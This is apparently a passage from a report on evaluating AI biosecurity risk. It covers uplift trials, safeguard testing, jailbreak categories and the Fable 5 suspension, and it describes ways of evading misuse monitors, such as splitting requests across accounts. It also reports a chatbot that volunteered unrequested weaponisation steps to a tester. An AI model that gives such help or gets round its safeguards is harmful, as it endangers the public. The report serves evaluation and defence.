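The earlier of two public laboratory studies was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by Romero-Severson and colleagues, describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. The researchers randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use only the internet. Three people in the ChatGPT group completed the three-day task on the first attempt, compared with one in the internet-only group. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four in the ChatGPT group and three in the internet-only group, and chemical analysis confirmed the product for three and two people respectively.

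With groups this small, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large in the model's favour about 26% of the time. Only an extreme split, such as five against one, would have been statistically significant. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes a difference between the groups harder to detect. The researchers learned more by watching the volunteers. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT that used video and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

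Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should focus on recording how people succeed and fail, because people and settings vary too much for a formal test to be useful. Vaccaro and colleagues instead want larger samples and stricter advance planning. Observation is better for finding out where a model helps, but a developer that claims uplift is small needs an upper limit on it, which can only come from a large enough comparison.

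The second study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, is the largest public trial of this kind. Its 153 novices worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The schedule had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About 81% of the participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. All received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to the model group and 76 to the internet-only group.

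The participants faced five tasks: accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The tasks were separate and used safe materials, but together they drew on skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, equipment instructions or human help. They had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and they could try as often as they liked.

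The organisers put more work into the control group than Zhang and colleagues had. They blocked language models, including AI summaries in search results, on both the devices and the network. Participants could read online forums but could not post questions or use messaging or email. Four of the 76 later admitted to using AI tools occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusion. The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. This removed one layer of safeguards but did not make the models helpful-only.

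Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who judged their work did not, because two coordinators collected the samples and mixed the groups together before anyone assessed them. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the models, helped fund the study and advised on its design but had no authority over the design.

The primary endpoint was completion of the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). Hong and colleagues counted 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. This is standard practice, because people who drop out may differ from those who stay, and excluding them would undo the random assignment.

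The results for each task are below. A ratio above 1 favours the model group. Some of the percentages are calculated from the researchers' published ratios and differences.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
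| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Cell culture came closest to a clear result, where the model group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). The researchers did not correct for the number of tasks, so this result is only suggestive.

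Readers need a trial's pre-registered plan to tell a justified change from an attempt to get a better result. After their trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of its original level because participants had received too little material to reach it. They made the change before anyone doing the analysis knew which participants were in which group, and they reported it.

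Hong and colleagues also looked at partial progress. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the control group got that far. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has usually passed the first four. A statistical model that allowed for this gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

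Finally, they pooled all five tasks in a post-hoc analysis, meaning one devised after seeing the results. They estimate that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62; the upper end matches that of the primary result by coincidence). They put the probability of any positive effect at 85.5%. For the core sequence alone, the same method gives 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

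Pooling makes the estimate more precise, but only if the tasks resemble one another. Much of the information comes from pipetting and cell culture, where many people succeeded. The model is based on the assumption that the same effect applies to the harder tasks, but there were too few successes on those tasks to test it.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the two results and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. This reading is reasonable, but the studies differ in several other ways.

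Zhang and Hong measured success differently. Six of Zhang's eight sets consisted of separate short questions that could each earn credit, while Hong's participants had to complete all three demanding tasks to count as successful. Only 12 people in the model group completed the cloning task, so at most 12 could have completed all three, however much the models helped with growing cells.

A lack of physical skill also may not fully explain why novices failed the cloning task. Participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and materials, largely on a screen, and the models often gave them incorrect sequences and the wrong materials. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but got them right at a similar rate. Better software could remove this obstacle even if novices' manual skills didn't improve.

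*ABC-Bench* (2026), the paper behind the coding tasks in Zhang's study, provides some evidence that a result on screen can carry over to the laboratory. It describes how OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a protocol that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA successfully. However, the robot supplied the manual skill, and a novice attacker may not have access to such a robot. The demonstration also had no control group.

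Physical skill mattered too. Both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows sterile technique or the look of healthy cells better than text can. The trial's designers had expected cell culture to be difficult because it relies on this kind of tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at it, however, so tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier for some techniques than experts assume.

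People used the models poorly in both studies, so poor use cannot be the whole explanation. In the laboratory, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Poor use may still have hurt results more in the laboratory, because a beginner who cannot recognise a bad answer has to act on it to find out that it is wrong. During the trial, the model group's belief that AI was helping them declined, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

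A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails, which leaves little visible difference between groups even if the help is real. The laboratory trial had this problem on its primary endpoint. Zhang's novices without models also scored only about 5%, but the effect of using a model was still large and clear. Zhang and colleagues collected many answers from some participants, whereas each person in the laboratory trial contributed a single success or failure to the primary endpoint.

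The age of the models explains little of the disagreement, because both studies used models from the same generation, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Age matters much more when applying either study's results to the models of late 2026.

A better test would give the same novices both on-screen and laboratory tasks and check whether their on-screen scores predict their laboratory results. Neither study did this. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly propose that researchers show that a proxy task predicts performance on comparable tasks before they use it to draw conclusions about a dangerous one. Until someone runs such a test, a large gain in on-screen scores is good evidence that novices can obtain better information but weak evidence that they can finish the laboratory work.

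### Could the laboratory trial have detected a moderate effect?

Hong's result could mean that models of mid-2025 gave novices little help with difficult laboratory work. The model group did no better on the primary endpoint, the models made serious errors in the cloning task, and people who used them more did not clearly do better. The result could also mean that the models gave moderate help and the trial was too small to show it.

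A power calculation helps to decide between them. Power is the probability that a trial will produce a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size is real. When the outcome is a simple success or failure, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ is the rate with it. The value of a depends on the significance threshold and is 1.96 for the usual two-sided 5% test. The value of b depends on the desired power and is 0.84 for 80%.

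Suppose that 6.6% succeed without a model, as in the trial, and that access to a model doubles this to 13.2%. Then:

- (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
- 0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868 = 0.1762
- (0.132 − 0.066)² = 0.004356
- n = 7.84 × 0.1762 / 0.004356 ≈ 317

A common variant of the formula gives 321, so the trial needed about 320 people in each group but had 76 in one and 77 in the other. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and lowers the requirement to about 250. They also used an exact test for small counts, which raises it by roughly a tenth. Under any of these assumptions, the trial had less than a third of the people it needed.

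The required number changes quickly with the size of the effect:

| Effect of the model | Success rate with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9.9% | about 1,090 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | about 320 |
| 3 times | 19.8% | about 100 |
| 5 times | 33.0% | about 30 |

These figures assume the same 6.6% base rate, two-sided test and 80% power. Hong and colleagues' calculation after the trial leads to the same conclusion. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. At this base rate, an odds ratio of 2 means that 12.4% of the model group succeeds.

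The researchers planned for 75 people per group, which would have been enough if their pilot estimates had held. The pilot work suggested that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence. At those rates, a one-sided test with 90% power needs 72 people per group. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. Both sets of estimates were too high for the novices in the trial, which lost most of its power as a result.

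On the RNA task, 18.2% of the model group reached the intermediate milestone, compared with 9.2% of the internet-only group. The model group's rate was about double, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.084).

The second reading is therefore possible, but low statistical power is not evidence of a hidden effect. The cell culture and partial progress results are better evidence, and they favour some real help. The cloning results count against assuming that this help extended to every difficult task. Overall, the data best fit a modest benefit, though no benefit and a doubling are both still plausible.

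An effect on the core sequence as large as the average gain in Zhang's study looks unlikely, because that gain corresponds to about 3.5 times, above the upper limit of 2.62. The comparison is rough, since the lower end of Zhang's interval corresponds to about 2.4 times, which is below that limit. Even so, the laboratory result provides some evidence about the size of the effect.

### What a trial on a rare outcome can and cannot rule out

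Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers choose the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. At a base rate of 6.6%, detecting a fivefold increase would require just over 50 people per group. The laboratory trial was large enough for that, and its interval excludes a fivefold increase on the core sequence. Detecting a doubling by the same standard would require about 530 people per group. Whether the trial was adequate therefore depends on a non-statistical judgment about how large an increase would be dangerous.

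A claim of no meaningful uplift requires an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance how large an effect they would still regard as negligible, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. A finding of "no significant difference" is much weaker, because a small trial can miss a real effect. Hong's interval reaches 2.62, so the result does not support a claim that uplift on the core sequence was less than twofold.

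Ratios can also obscure the absolute change in a rare outcome. The difference on the primary endpoint was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to +6.9. The trial could not have detected an increase of one point, which would mean ten more people completing the sequence among 1,000 determined people. How serious that would be depends on how many people try and on the obstacles the trial left out. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials from outside, or combine the tasks into one project.

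If nobody in a group of n people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 77 people, this is about 4%. A report that "no novice succeeded" means little unless it also gives the number of novices and the time they had.

The opposite mistake is possible when the control group has no successes. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the uplift ratio as infinite in that case, and take this as a warning that a model has given people an entirely new ability. But one success among 77 people with models and none among 76 without would also give an infinite ratio, and if the models had no effect, a single success would still fall in the model group about half the time. Such a warning should require several successes or a repeat of the trial.

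The choice of task can prevent many of these problems. Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer tasks that almost nobody can complete without a model, because a task that most of the control group can do leaves little room for improvement. Such tasks are good for detecting a dramatic effect, but a modest one will go undetected when most people in both groups fail, as the laboratory trial shows. If 20% of the control group could finish, about 80 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate with 80% power. Large pilot studies are the safest way to find a task of that difficulty, since expert guesses were so inaccurate.

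Researchers can also give participants more time or make an intermediate step the primary endpoint. More people reach an earlier step, which makes the comparison more sensitive, but they may never finish the whole task. Recruiting more people is the most direct solution and the most expensive. In trials with hazardous content, it also means that more people learn something about making a biological threat, which OpenAI gave as one reason for stopping at 100 participants.

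### Trials with newer models

No randomised laboratory trial of novices using a model released in 2026 appears to be public. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) still relies on Hong's trial of mid-2025 models for this question. The newer evidence comes mainly from written work, such as the PhD biologists' protocols described in Hindustan Times, and from participants' estimates of how much the model helped, as in the Mythos 5.2 exercise. Neither shows how many beginners would now succeed at the laboratory tasks.

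One difficulty is that developers can release new models before a trial's results are published. Hong's participants finished in August 2025, but the paper appeared in February 2026, after newer models had been released. GPT-5 came out while the trial was still running. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to earlier trials, and running new trials only as spot checks and for models with high predicted uplift. This is sensible, but there are too few comparable laboratory trials to fit the regression reliably, and the existing trial shows how far laboratory results can differ from benchmark scores.

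Romero-Severson and colleagues offer an approach that is more practical for now, which is to use a large trial to find the exact points at which a model helps or misleads people, then turn those points into a benchmark for later models. Hong and colleagues already have detailed logs of what their participants asked, so researchers could put the same questions about DNA sequences and materials to a current model and count the errors. If most of the errors are gone, the 2025 result is a poor guide to current risk, and a new trial becomes urgent.

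## Testing the safeguards and deciding what the results mean

Uplift trials and helpful-only tests measure what a model can do. Customers may get much less from the released product, which has refusals, filters and account checks that the testers removed. People often confuse the two. McCaslin and colleagues warn about developers who report only results from a model with its safeguards on. Such a model looks less dangerous than it would be once someone found a jailbreak, a way of prompting it that gets past the safeguards. It is equally wrong to treat a helpful-only score as a measure of what the public can get.

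### The layers between a user and the model

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists the safeguards that developers use or are considering. Four kinds matter most for testing.

| Layer | What it does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline dangerous requests | Leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and further training can undo it |
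| Filters | Check requests and answers automatically and block dangerous ones | Miss some disguised requests and block some legitimate science |
| Account monitoring | Looks for suspicious patterns over time, even when no single request sets off a filter | Cannot easily tell abuse from ordinary research, and may intrude on privacy |
| Vetted access | Limits some abilities to people or organisations the developer has checked | Credentials are hard to verify, and the checks can keep out legitimate users |

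Refusal training and automated filtering were the only safeguards that appeared in every Forum member's safety framework. Some developers also remove dangerous material from the training data, but a model may infer the missing knowledge from what remains, and it may also lose useful knowledge of biology.

The Forum recommends combining several imperfect layers that fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose each of three layers misses one dangerous request in ten. If they fail independently, only one request in a thousand gets past all three, but if the same disguise works against every layer, one in ten does. Testers therefore need to attack each layer separately as well as the whole product. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused dangerous requests without its external filters, and a test of the full product alone would have missed that weakness.

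Some filters redirect a request instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic's launch post, when Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its filters passed most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Testers of that product therefore have to judge the older model's answers too. They should also ask who can use the model by another route. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such route, which an attack on the public product would not have revealed.

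### Who attacks the safeguards, and what counts as a failure

Safeguard testing needs skill in both red-teaming and biology, which few people combine. Most expert red-teamers cannot judge whether a biological answer is dangerous, according to OpenAI, and most biologists have little practice getting round a model's defences. OpenAI uses both groups and pairs them up for its most sophisticated tests. Their job is to try to defeat the full set of defences, as a determined and well-funded adversary would.

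The tests of Fable 5 give an idea of the effort involved, although the published results mainly concern cybersecurity. Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. This included a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding faults. In over 1,000 hours, the bounty produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. AISI made some progress towards one in a brief testing period. The launch post gives no matching figures for biology, where the filters blocked nearly everything.

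If testers find no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as about three per 1,000 hours, or one for every 330 hours of work, by the same rule of thumb that applies to trials with no successes. A small group could put in 330 hours over a few months. This estimate assumes that real attackers are about as skilled as the testers and that every hour is equally productive, neither of which is certain.

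Some bypasses are more serious than others. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes universal jailbreaks from narrow ones, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour, and from minor ones, which reach only the "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution. A minor bypass shows that the filter can be wrong, but gives an attacker almost nothing. A narrow one is harder to judge in biology, because its usefulness depends on whether the attacker needs help with every stage of a project or only with the stage it unlocks.

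Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. Its goal is to make the remaining ones take so much time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. This approach suits cybercrime, where an attacker profits by repeating an attack, better than biology, where one successful series of conversations might be enough. OpenAI told Axios in 2025 that its detection systems would need "near perfection", with human reviewers quickly catching whatever the automated systems missed.

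Test planners should decide in advance which answers count as dangerous, and have a biologist check whether each answer is accurate and usable. The report should state the testers' skills, the hours they spent, and whether monitoring detected them. If an attacker gets one useful answer and then loses the account, the filters failed but the monitoring worked.

The test should also count harmless requests that the product blocks, since a model that refuses all biology requests would pass a test that only checks for refusals. SecureBio has built a test called BioTIER that checks whether a model keeps declining dangerous requests when someone rewords or disguises them, and whether it still helps with harmless biology.

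### The April 2026 dispute over public information

In April 2026, several biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies told The New York Times that the chatbots had given them detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. According to SFist's summary of the article, a chatbot advised David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, on making a known pathogen harder to treat and on releasing it. It added steps he had not requested, "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". The chatbot's developer strengthened its safeguards after his test, but Relman considered the changes insufficient. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, described answers that combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning.

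Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm. Both accounts could be accurate, because every fact may be public even though an untrained person could not have found the facts, discarded the wrong ones and put the rest in order. Relman's best evidence is the advice he did not ask for, because a search engine is little help to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

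Relman's experience is weaker evidence about novices. An expert asks better questions than a beginner and recognises a good answer, so he may have got more out of the chatbot than most users could. Many of the experts' colleagues also think that an attack would still take considerable expertise, even with a chatbot's help.

Comparing the models' advice with what people can assemble from the internet could settle much of the dispute. Independent biologists would read the full transcripts in confidence and mark each step as right or wrong. People with the same background as the imagined attacker would then get the same goal, the same amount of time and only the internet. The companies' defence would hold if these people assembled equally good advice, but if they fell far short, it would not matter that each piece was public. The organisers would also have to repeat the original requests on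 the product now on sale and record whether anyone used a jailbreak, because the answers may have come from a version or a method that ordinary users never encounter. The comparison would test the claim the companies made, but not whether the advice works in a laboratory.

### The "cannot rule it out" standard

Developers rarely have such clean evidence when they must decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is an example. The company's tests included virology tasks, questions about biological weapons, expert red-teaming and a trial in which people planned how to acquire a weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group in the trial had only eight to ten participants, who had up to two days to write a plan. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

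Participants with Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those with only the internet, about half of Anthropic's fivefold mark, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. By contrast, Anthropic saw no uplift in a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people, but the protocols were basic and even the internet-only group did surprisingly well.

Anthropic turned on the stronger safeguards without claiming that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology without definitive evidence that it met the definition. A month earlier, the company had conceded that its assessments relied on assumptions about weapons development that are hard to test, and argued that it was unacceptable to wait for an attack before choosing safeguards.

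The reasoning is easier to examine as an inequality. Stronger safeguards are worth having when

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the model really has the dangerous ability, L is the expected harm that the safeguards would prevent if it does, and C is their cost to legitimate users. If L is 100 times C, the developer should act once p exceeds 1%. A demand for proof would mean waiting until p was close to 100%, which makes no sense when the possible harm is so much greater than the cost. The standard also suits the available tests, which are better at showing that a weak model lacks an ability than at showing that a strong model has it. And a developer that controls access to its model can relax the safeguards later, whereas it cannot undo an attack.

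But the standard leaves out C and treats a 2% probability the same as a 60% one. Read literally, it would apply to every model, because no test can bring p down to zero. It is useful only if the developer decides beforehand what result would count as ruling the ability out. Benchmarks can seldom provide such a result now, because newer models pass nearly all the easy tests.

Legitimate biologists bear much of the burden of these safeguards. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which affected people who wanted to understand a laboratory result or study for a course. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to separate dangerous work from legitimate work. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic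 components of snake venom. Some scientists told The New York Times that tighter restrictions could hold back medical discoveries. One of the researchers it interviewed, Brian Hie of Stanford, has used an AI system to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria.

In August, Anthropic retrained the filter to divert about 85% fewer biology requests, a large improvement for students, patients and doctors. Anthropic admitted that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development because it still diverted requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design. The company now offers verified life scientists versions with looser safeguards, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* mentions an access programme developed with the US government.

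The August change also makes the original decision easier to assess. If Anthropic could remove 85% of the diversions without losing much protection, most of the diverted requests had been harmless. Anthropic replies that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. It checked that the new filter "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not say what share of those requests the filter misses, so outsiders cannot tell whether protection fell.

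### One system card, step by step

Anthropic, for example, combined such evidence when assessing Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a limited group in April 2026. Public notes on the model's system card, in pages titled *Section 1*, *Section 2* and *CB Threat Models*, record the main biological results.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Virology uplift trial: critical failures per participant | 4.3 with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 |
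| Virology uplift trial: mean score out of 1 | From 0.27 (control group) to 0.68 (Mythos Preview as an agent) |
| Long-form virology tasks | 0.79 to 1.00 across the models tested |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.574, against a range of 0.40 to 0.57 across the models |
| Predicting function from a genetic sequence | Above the 75th percentile of leading US specialists, but not consistently at the 90th |

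The automated virology tests could not rule out that Mythos Preview had reached CB-1, the threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons. Its scores on the long-form tasks were close to the maximum, and its score on the Virology Capabilities Test was more than double that of human experts. The tests barely distinguished it from its predecessors, so they could provide little more information about its capabilities.

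The uplift trial was more informative but also more ambiguous. People made fewer critical errors with Mythos Preview than with the older model, but they still averaged more than four, and one could be enough to ruin a plan. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model had probably crossed CB-1, partly because it gives specific, actionable information that saves even experts a lot of time. That is relevant, but CB-1 concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, who may benefit less if they cannot tell when the model is wrong. Anthropic's conclusion is best read as another precautionary one.

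Anthropic also rated the risk of a catastrophe involving known weapons as very low. This is consistent with the verdict on CB-1, which concerns the model's abilities, because the risk rating also takes the safeguards into account. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at hacking, not because of biology.

Anthropic has been less willing to treat a model as having crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, on the basis of doubt alone. In the June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it judged that the model did not reach CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The model also beat specialised protein models at predicting whether altered versions of a simple virus's outer shell would assemble, without any training aimed at that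 task. In July, Anthropic included this test and one on designing RNA sequences in its automated CB-2 tests for Claude Opus 5.

In August, Anthropic changed the threshold. The Next Web reports that it had covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its models might provide significant uplift but did not meet the new definition. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring every other path to a novel weapon. He also expects developers to adjust a threshold whenever a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

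That criticism is fair, because a threshold loses much of its value if the developer can redefine it when a model gets close. But Anthropic's actions were more cautious than its verdict. Before Fable 5's release, it widened its biology filters because it was "no longer certain" that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. It applied "cannot rule it out" reasoning to the safeguards without declaring that the model had reached CB-2.

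### A checklist for reading system cards

Readers can follow this kind of reasoning only if the developer publishes enough detail. The STREAM reporting standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and readers can also use it as a checklist.

| Part of the report | What it should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The ability and threat model that each test concerns; the scores that would rule the ability in or out; an example question and answer |
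| Test construction and grading | The number of questions; their format and scoring method; how the developer wrote and checked the marking criteria |
| – with human graders | Who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed |
| – with an automated grader | Which model it was, how it graded, and whether anyone compared it with people or other graders |
| Elicitation | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test; the methods used to get the model's best performance |
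| Model performance | Typical or best scores; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline: people took the test | Who they were and how the developer recruited them; their scores and any differences from the model's test; how the testers got their best performance |
| Baseline: no people took the test | Why not, and what the developer used for comparison instead |
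| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and the evidence for it; what result would have overturned it, and whether the developer registered this in advance; predictions for the near future; the time allowed for interpreting results before release; any notable disagreements |

A reviewer gives the report one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and none otherwise. Only the main document counts, so a human baseline in the original benchmark paper earns no points if the system card leaves it out. This rule is strict, but it spares readers from piecing the evidence together.

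Readers can misinterpret a score if the report leaves out even small details of the test. For its o3 model, OpenAI made a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols harder and more realistic by switching to open-ended answers. A reader who missed the change would compare the score with results from an easier test. Claims that a model scores "above human average" are just as hard to interpret if the report does not describe the humans.

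The criteria on interpretation are the most useful for checking a threshold decision, because outsiders need to know what result would have reversed it. The time for interpretation can be very short. SecureBio submitted its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra four days before OpenAI released the model.

A high STREAM score only means the developer reported its benchmarks well. A developer could describe a poor test in full detail, draw the wrong conclusion and still meet every criterion. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

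### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government had to judge a product's safeguards without an agreed procedure for doing so. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known use of such powers in this way and noted that a US official had confirmed the directive.

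The concern was about hacking rather than biology, because Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic's first statement mentioned a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. *Redeploying Fable 5*, its later account, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

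Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The company reported that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). His statement does not specify which test the model had failed or later passed.

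Accounts of the episode differ on some details. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, put the suspension at about three weeks and Fortune put it at two weeks, while Anthropic's dates give 18 days. SecureBio repeats a report that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, but Anthropic's two posts mention no deadline, only that the order took effect immediately. Nearly all the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in showing that the bypass was minor. Its comparison with weaker models is still the most useful evidence available, because others can repeat it.

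After the episode, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 regardless of the other factors. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would probably have scored at or near 0. Officials might have disagreed, but they would have had to specify which part of the rating they disputed.

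The scale would need major changes to work for biology. A tester can run the same hacking task on a weaker model and see within minutes whether the code works. Nobody can check a plan for a biological weapon that way, so officials would have to rely on expert judgement or slow laboratory work on proxy tasks.

Comparing a bypass with existing tools creates another difficulty, which also affects the companies' answer in the April dispute. As weaker models improve, the same dangerous answer adds less to what an attacker could already get, so its rating falls. That rating is a sensible basis for deciding whether to suspend one product, but it would be a poor measure of the overall danger because it could reach 0 just when every widely available model gives the same harmful help.

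## Detecting misuse and deciding what to report

When a filter blocks a dangerous answer, the developer still has to decide whether to do nothing, close the user's account, tell a regulator or call the police. It usually has little evidence beyond the conversations and some account data, and most people who ask about pathogens have ordinary reasons.

### From automatic flag to account action

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of violence in general, and its 2025 post on biology adds some details. Together they give this sequence:

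1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. If an answer about biology looks unsafe, a monitor blocks it and triggers an automated review.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation in context, including the account's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules or pass it on for closer review.
3. If the breach justifies a ban, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones. The user can appeal.
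4. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk against structured criteria.
5. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

OpenAI does not publish the structured criteria or say how many cases reach each step, so outsiders can understand the procedure but cannot judge how well it works.

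Automated monitors miss some misuse. In simulated tests in 2025, the monitor for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models blocked 98.7% of risky prompts, according to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. The tests did not cover users who reword a blocked prompt and try again, and OpenAI relied on human oversight to catch them. The Frontier Model Forum says users can also avoid detection by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts or spreading it over several accounts.

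Misuse is harder to trace when business customers build their own products on a developer's model, as many do. According to OpenAI's guide for software developers, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning if an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access. The organisation may be an innocent company with one dangerous customer, whom only the company can identify.

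Bans also affect people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals in the second half of 2024. About 4% of appeals succeeded, but this doesn't give the true error rate because most banned users never appealed and the figures cover every kind of violation.

### What a reviewer can infer about intent

Reviewers can judge the text of a conversation fairly well. With a biologist's help, they can tell whether a request breaks the rules and whether the answer would be useful to an attacker. They can see whether the user kept rewording a refused request or came back under another account. But they cannot verify the user's stated purpose, see what the user asks a competitor's model, or find out whether the user has a laboratory.

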